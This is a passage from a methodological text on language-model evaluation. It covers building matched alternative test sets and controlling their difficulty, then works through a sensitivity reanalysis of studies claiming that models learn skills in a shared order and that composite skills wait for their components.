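Builders should write the alternative set, or at least fix the rule for making it, before they see any results on it. The rule should also cover the format, the scoring and the balance of right answers. For false-belief stories, a builder could take Kosinski's 20 unexpected-contents tasks and 20 unexpected-transfer tasks, and apply each of Ullman's four changes for that task type to every one. This would give 160 altered stories and a failure rate for each change. Trying alterations until a model fails can find striking examples of failure, but it doesn't show how often the model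 fails.

Difficulty is harder to control. Builders can run models from outside the comparison on both sets, sort the items into bands by how many of those models solve them, and draw the same number of items from each set within a band. If possible, they should match the sets using one group of outside models and check the match using another. Careful matching can still leave a small gap in difficulty, as it did with Li's matched sets of MMLU questions.

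Any remaining gap serves as a baseline. If outside models with similar scores lose 5 points on the new items and the model under test loses 12, about 7 points of its drop need another explanation. The outside models must have similar scores because, as the first example showed, the same increase in difficulty lowers some models' scores more than others'.

This method fails if no outside model has the ability yet. All items then look equally hard, and builders have to rely on human solve rates, as GSM1k's builders did. They should not simply ask a language model to write items of a given difficulty. Zhou and Xu (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, had models judge items from a large reading and writing test. The best model, GPT-4.1, agreed with the true levels at only 0.578, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. More capable models tended to call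 most items easy.

Finally, people should answer every new item without seeing the key. If they disagree with the key or with one another, the builder should fix or remove the item before testing any models. The original items need the same check. Otherwise, the new set may look easier only because it has fewer mistakes.

*Fantastic Bugs* (2025) describes a statistical method that can reduce this work by flagging items with unusual patterns of right and wrong answers. When experts reviewed the flagged items, they found that up to 84% were faulty. But the method assumes that one underlying ability explains the scores. A sound item that favours one model family could also look unusual, so experts should make the final decision.

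## Vary the task list and the analysis: a study of skill order and its reanalysis

Two teams with the same models and the same answers can disagree about what emerged because they list the tasks or define emergence differently. A *sensitivity analysis* measures how much such decisions matter. Researchers write down the defensible options for each decision, repeat the analysis under every combination, and report all the results, including those that go against their claim. A sensitivity analysis mostly reuses the same data, unlike the bootstrap, which applies one method to resampled data.

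Two task lists, seven measures of when a task emerges, two comparison groups and the choice of whether to drop some suspect tasks already give 2 × 7 × 2 × 2 = 56 analyses. Social scientists call a large set of analyses like this a multiverse analysis. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) applies one to published studies, with the options fixed in advance, and reports that computational failures were much more common than the literature suggests. Evaluators should therefore also count the analyses that give no answer. In work on emergence, this commonly happens because a task never reaches the threshold and so has no emergence time.

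The analyses all use the same models, so 12 positive results out of 14 are much weaker evidence than 12 successes in 14 independent experiments. Some analyses also fit the question better than others, so their results should not count equally. A decision that changes the sign of the result is the most useful thing to look for, because the claim then depends on that decision.

### The order in which skills emerge

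In April 2026, Liu and colleagues proposed that different language models learn skills in much the same order, and learn the parts of a skill before the whole. They tested this with 53 simple tasks and 38 composite tasks. The simple tasks include capitalising a letter, turning a verb into its "-ing" form, naming a country's capital, and solving puzzles from a 1976 kit of psychological tests. Each composite task chains simple operations. For example, a model has to turn "run" into "RUNNING".

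The team wanted varied operations with unambiguous answers, simple enough for a model with 1 billion parameters to learn eventually. They took several tasks from earlier research on the inner workings of models. These selection criteria are sensible, but they narrow the claim. All 38 composites include a letter-level operation, such as capitalising, reversing or picking out the first letter. Models read text as tokens rather than letters, so these composites may not behave like other composite tasks, such as mathematical problems with several steps.

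In the main analysis, a task emerges at the first checkpoint where accuracy passes 80%. For each pair of models, Liu and colleagues calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if both models learn the tasks in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The correlations averaged .81 over 45 pairs and ranged from .64 to .93. (The text describes nine models, which would make 36 pairs, but the table of correlations has ten.)

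They also ran a small sensitivity analysis of their own, on 36 pairs, with four definitions of emergence.

| A task emerges when accuracy first reaches | Mean correlation | Lowest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | .86 | .60 |
| 80%, for three checkpoints in a row | .79 | .60 |
| Half of the model's own best score on the task | .53 | .09 |
| 80% of the model's own best score on the task | .50 | .08 |

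Moving the fixed threshold makes little difference, but switching to a relative threshold removes much of the agreement. Liu and colleagues argue that relative thresholds are misleading for weak models. A model whose best score on a task is 10% passes the relative threshold at 5%, when it still can't do the task in any useful sense. They conclude that skills become usable in the same order across models.

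Another possible reason is that Liu and colleagues put all the tasks a model never learns together at the end of the order. Suppose two models are tested on 90 tasks, neither ever learns the same 30, and they learn the other 60 in unrelated orders. The rank correlation is still about .69, because both models have those 30 tasks tied for last place. Under a relative threshold, many of the 30 would get their own emergence times, mostly from noise, and the correlation would fall.

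This happened to some extent, since composites that reverse a word usually scored zero throughout training. Agreement about which tasks are hard is a real finding, but it differs from agreement about order. Evaluators can separate the two by also reporting the correlation for only the tasks that both models learned.

### Do composites wait for their components?

Liu and colleagues then compared each composite with its components. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite emerged no earlier than either component. In 19 cases it emerged before only one of them, and in three it emerged before both. All three of these strong inversions involved the same component, a task called first_letter.

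If a composite and its two components emerged in random order, the composite would come last a third of the time and first a third of the time. The actual figures are 71% and 4%, so the order is clearly not random. However, the 71% includes ties and composites that the model never learned. Composites also require more steps, so under exact-match scoring they would tend to emerge late even if learning the components didn't help.

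Separating these explanations requires comparing composites with simple tasks that are *not* their components. *Coupled Scaling* (Wang, September 2026) addressed a related question using data released by Liu and colleagues. If prerequisites fix the order of learning, different models should learn two linked tasks in the same order more often than two unlinked tasks.

The released data cover four models: Pythia-6.9B, Amber-7B, OLMo2-1B and OLMo2-7B. For each pair of tasks, Wang calculated the share of model pairs that ranked the two tasks in the same order, leaving out pairs in which either model had a tie. If all four models learned "plural" before "plural in capitals", agreement is 100%. If one model disagrees, only three of the six pairs of models agree, so agreement drops to 50%. The measure doesn't depend on which task came first, so four models that all learned the composite first would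 also score 100%.

Wang drew up two task lists because Liu and colleagues' files describe the prerequisite links between tasks in two ways. The first list follows their analysis code and has 29 tasks with 46 links. The second follows the labels in their dataset and has 27 tasks with 27 links. Much of the difference arises because the code treats a simple reversal task as a component of every composite that reverses a word, while the dataset labels include no such component. Neither reading is obviously wrong, so it makes sense to run the analysis on both lists.

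Wang measured timing in seven ways. Five use fixed accuracy thresholds from 30% to 70%. The sixth uses the checkpoint where accuracy rises most steeply, and the seventh uses the area under the curve, which is the average accuracy over all checkpoints. A task with a larger area counts as earlier.

On the first list, the results by type of pair were as follows.

| Pair of tasks | Agreement, steepest rise | Agreement, area |
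|---|---|---|
| A composite and its component | 87.1% | 90.6% |
| Two unrelated simple tasks | 59.3% | 77.8% |
| Two unrelated tasks, one more complex than the other | 91.0% | 89.0% |

The first two rows show gaps of 27.8 and 12.8 points, which seem to come mostly from differences in task complexity rather than from prerequisites. A linked pair always contains a simple task and a composite, while the second row has only simple tasks, so the comparison changes both complexity and the prerequisite link. In the third row, the tasks differ in complexity but have no link, and agreement is about as high as for linked pairs.

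### Holding the composite fixed

A *matched contrast* compares two groups that share a chosen feature, so that this feature cannot explain the difference between them. Wang matched on the composite task. For example, the composite that turns "run" into "RUNNING" has two components, forming the "-ing" word and capitalising. Wang averaged the models' agreement about the order of this composite and each component, then subtracted their average agreement about the order of the same composite and each unrelated simple task, such as forming a plural. Each composite counts equally in the final average.

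| Measure and list | Unmatched gap | Matched gap | Range for the matched gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steepest rise, first list | +27.8 | −6.8 | −17.5 to +3.3 |
| Steepest rise, second list | +19.2 | −10.3 | −22.8 to −1.1 |
| Area, first list | +12.8 | +2.9 | −3.5 to +9.3 |
| Area, second list | +14.2 | +8.4 | −3.1 to +20.9 |

The figures are percentage points, and the ranges cover the central 95% of results when Wang redrew the composites. The gap changes sign on both lists when measured by steepest rise. It shrinks but stays positive when measured by area. The five thresholds also give positive matched gaps on both lists, but these rest on only nine composites in the first list and four in the second. Twelve of the 14 matched results are positive, but only two of the 14 ranges exclude zero, one above it and one below.

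A negative gap does not show that prerequisites are irrelevant. Two tasks are more likely to emerge in the same order in different models if they emerge far apart, and a composite may well emerge soon after its components. Suppose a component typically emerges at checkpoint 10, its composite at checkpoint 11 and an unrelated simple task at checkpoint 6, and each time varies between models with a standard deviation of one checkpoint. The order of the linked pair will then match between two models only about 64% of the time, while the order of the unlinked pair will nearly always match. The matched gap would be about −36 points even if no model could learn the composite without the component.

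Wang treats the matched contrast as descriptive and notes that it does not control for the difficulty, format or frequency of the simple tasks. A stronger design would also match the unrelated tasks to the components on when they usually emerge, but each list has only nine or ten simple tasks, which is too few to do this well. Another option is to test direction instead of agreement, by checking whether a composite emerges after its own components more often than after unrelated simple tasks of similar difficulty.

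### Redrawing, removing and reweighting

Wang varied several other decisions, and these checks explain why the two main measures disagree.

The first was to redraw the tasks. On the first list, the range for the unmatched gap ran from −8.5 to +81.8 points by steepest rise and from −4.0 to +32.2 by area. So even before matching, the gap depended heavily on which tasks were included. The ranges are wide partly because the method keeps a linked pair only if a draw includes both of its tasks. On average, a draw from 29 tasks includes about 18 different ones and about 40% of the pairs.

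The next check was for *degenerate* composites, in which one of the operations never changes the answer. One task asks for a French translation in lower case, but the French answers are all in lower case already, so the task is the same as plain translation. Others ask the model to reverse a single letter. Liu and colleagues illustrate one of these with a whole country name, "AFGHANISTAN", but Wang found that the task's released items are single characters. Builders should therefore check the items themselves, because a task's name and example may not reveal that it is degenerate.

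Each list contained six degenerate composites, which accounted for 14 of the 46 links on the first list and nine of the 27 on the second. The order of a degenerate composite and its component is meaningless. Unless the two tie, their order comes from chance differences, such as which worked examples appear in the prompt. The code redraws these examples at every checkpoint for composites but not for simple tasks. Removing the six composites changed the matched gap by area from +2.9 to +4.0 on the first list and from +8.4 to +4.4 on the second. By steepest rise, the gaps became more negative, at −12.4 and −13.0.

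Wang also left out one model at a time. Without OLMo2-1B, the matched gap by steepest rise on the first list moved from −6.8 to +2.2, so its sign depended on that one model. The matched gap by area stayed positive whichever model Wang removed, ranging from +1.2 to +6.8 on the first list and from +6.8 to +10.5 on the second.

Reweighting the task pairs had the largest effect. The main analysis gives every pair the same weight, even when ties or missing values leave only two models to compare. Under the steepest-rise measure, 20 of the 31 usable linked pairs on the first list depended on one comparison between two models, as did 19 of the 27 pairs of simple tasks.

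| Weighting, first list | Unmatched gap, steepest rise | Unmatched gap, area |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair of tasks counts equally | +27.8 | +12.8 |
| Pairs count by their number of model comparisons | +1.7 | +14.2 |
| Only pairs that all four models ranked | −13.3 | +14.5 |

Giving more weight to better-measured pairs reduces the most impressive number in the original comparison, 27.8 points, almost to zero. It barely changes the gap by area, because nearly all the pairs in that comparison use all four models.

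The matched results also depend on fewer composites than they appear to. Measured by steepest rise, the contrast was exactly zero for 13 of the 17 usable composites on the first list, so the average of −6.8 points comes from the other four, whose contrasts average about −29 points. Measured by area, nine of 20 composites had a nonzero contrast.

Wang concludes that area is the better summary and that the results by steepest rise are only exploratory. Area is more stable, but it is not a good measure of timing because it mixes how early a model learns a task with how well it eventually does it. A task that starts at 40% and never improves has an area of 40%. A task that stays at zero for half of training and then jumps to 90% has an area of 45%, so it counts as the earlier of the two. An evaluator interested in emergence mainly wants to know how early the model learns a task.

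### A composite that scored higher than its component

Wang also checked which task emerged first. On the first list, components emerged no later than their composites in 63% to 69% of comparisons, depending on the threshold. Among comparisons that weren't ties, the component came first in only 25% to 28%, so the composite usually came first. Together, these figures imply that about half of all comparisons were ties.

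The inversions are better explained by poor measurement of some component skills than by models usually learning the whole before the part. They are concentrated in components that require the model to extract a letter. At one OLMo2 checkpoint, accuracy was 7% on finding a first letter but 81% on the composite task of finding the first letter and capitalising it. A model that gives the right capital letter four times out of five has usually found the first letter, so the 7% cannot be a fair measure of that skill.

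Wang attributes the difference to answer formats, which are stricter for these components than for their composites. Under exact match, a model that finds the right letter but presents it in the wrong form gets no credit. If the composite accepts the form the model tends to use, the model gets full marks for the same skill there and almost none on the component. The inputs may differ too. Liu and colleagues' example for first_letter is the sentence "the cat went up the tree", while their examples for the composites are single words.

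This probably accounts for the three strong inversions in the original study, since all of them involve first_letter. If so, the format problem made Liu and colleagues' hypothesis look worse than it is. To check, they could give the component and its composites the same inputs and scoring rule, then see whether the inversions disappear. Adding a second score that accepts the right letter in any form would take less work, because it can use the answers already collected.

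### Which claims survive

The reanalysis weakens the interpretation that models learn skills in a similar order because some skills are prerequisites for others. Once the composite is fixed, the extra agreement on linked tasks is small when measured by area, negative when measured by steepest rise, and rarely distinguishable from zero. The data come from four models that differ in size, training data and checkpoint spacing, so they could not have settled this question either way.

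It does not weaken the correlation of .81, which Wang did not test and which comes from more models, many more tasks and a different threshold. Wang's own numbers suggest that a shared order exists. Averaged over all 406 pairs of tasks on the first list, two models' orders by area matched 87% of the time, and on the second list they matched 82% of the time. Unrelated orders would match 50% of the time. The larger threats to the .81 are the relative thresholds and the tasks tied for last place, both of which Liu and colleagues could examine with their existing data.

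The reanalysis also doesn't address Liu and colleagues' third result, which concerns prediction. They used similarities between a model's internal activity on different tasks to predict the learning curve of a held-out composite task. The predictions followed the shape of the real curves well, with an average error of about 10 points of accuracy. This result, too, depends on the task list. When they predicted from simple tasks alone, the average error rose to about 24 points, so including other composite tasks made the predictions much more accurate.

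### Seventeen tasks out of 130

*Logic Before Language*, from August 2026, reuses the same suite of tasks to compare four small models trained on 100 billion tokens of ordinary text. Three of them were first trained on symbolic data, one on formal logical derivations and two on other kinds, while the fourth was trained only on the ordinary text. The main analysis of skills uses the 17 tasks on which at least one of the three models with symbolic training reached 80% accuracy. At the end of training, the model first trained on logic averaged 87.4% on these tasks, and the model without symbolic training averaged 77.3%.

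The 80% rule is fixed, but it selects tasks by model outputs, and those outputs come from three of the four models under comparison. A task that only the model without practice learned would be left out, which favours the other three. Among those three, a model that learns more tasks will have more of them on the list, including some where it was lucky. The lead of 10.1 points therefore applies to the tasks that models with symbolic practice can learn. If the models did equally well on the other 113 tasks, the lead across the whole suite would be 17 × 10.1 / 130, or about 1.3 points.

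Some tasks could easily have made the list by luck. Two of the 17 have only six true-or-false items each. A model that guesses will get at least five of the six right, and so score above 80%, about 11% of the time. If one such checkpoint is enough to list a task, 20 independent attempts would give a 90% chance of listing it, and each of the three models that could add a task had about 63 checkpoints. Another task has a single item, so its score is either 0% or 100%. If the 17 tasks count equally, that item can move a model's average by almost 6 points.

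The paper also compares the order in which the four models learned the tasks. The correlations range from .56 to .90, but each is based on only 10 to 15 tasks. With 15 tasks, a correlation of .56 has a 95% interval of roughly .06 to .83, so these estimates are too imprecise to show whether one kind of practice changes the order more than another.

To address the worry about cherry-picking, the appendix includes the learning curves for all 130 tasks, which is more than most papers provide. This rules out the worst case, in which researchers hide tasks that contradict their claim, and lets readers check whether the logic-trained model did badly on other tasks.

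But readers can't average 130 sets of printed curves by eye, and they could easily miss a small disadvantage spread over 113 tasks. A deficit of only about 1.5 points per task would cancel the lead on the other 17. The average over the full suite would show directly whether the lead depends on the choice of tasks, as would a sensitivity analysis with cut-offs of 60%, 70% and 90%, or with a minimum of 50 items per task. The full suite can add little to the claim about order, because a task that no model learns has no place in the order.

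The selection rule also needs to be clear. The main text keeps tasks that reached 80%, but the appendix describes the same 17 tasks as lacking a clear point of emergence, which seems to be the opposite. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026), which studies comparisons between models' internal representations, recommends that researchers report every condition they compared and the rule they used to select inputs. If the study stated its rule exactly and released each model's scores, other researchers could rebuild the list of 17, change the cut-off and see whether the result holds.
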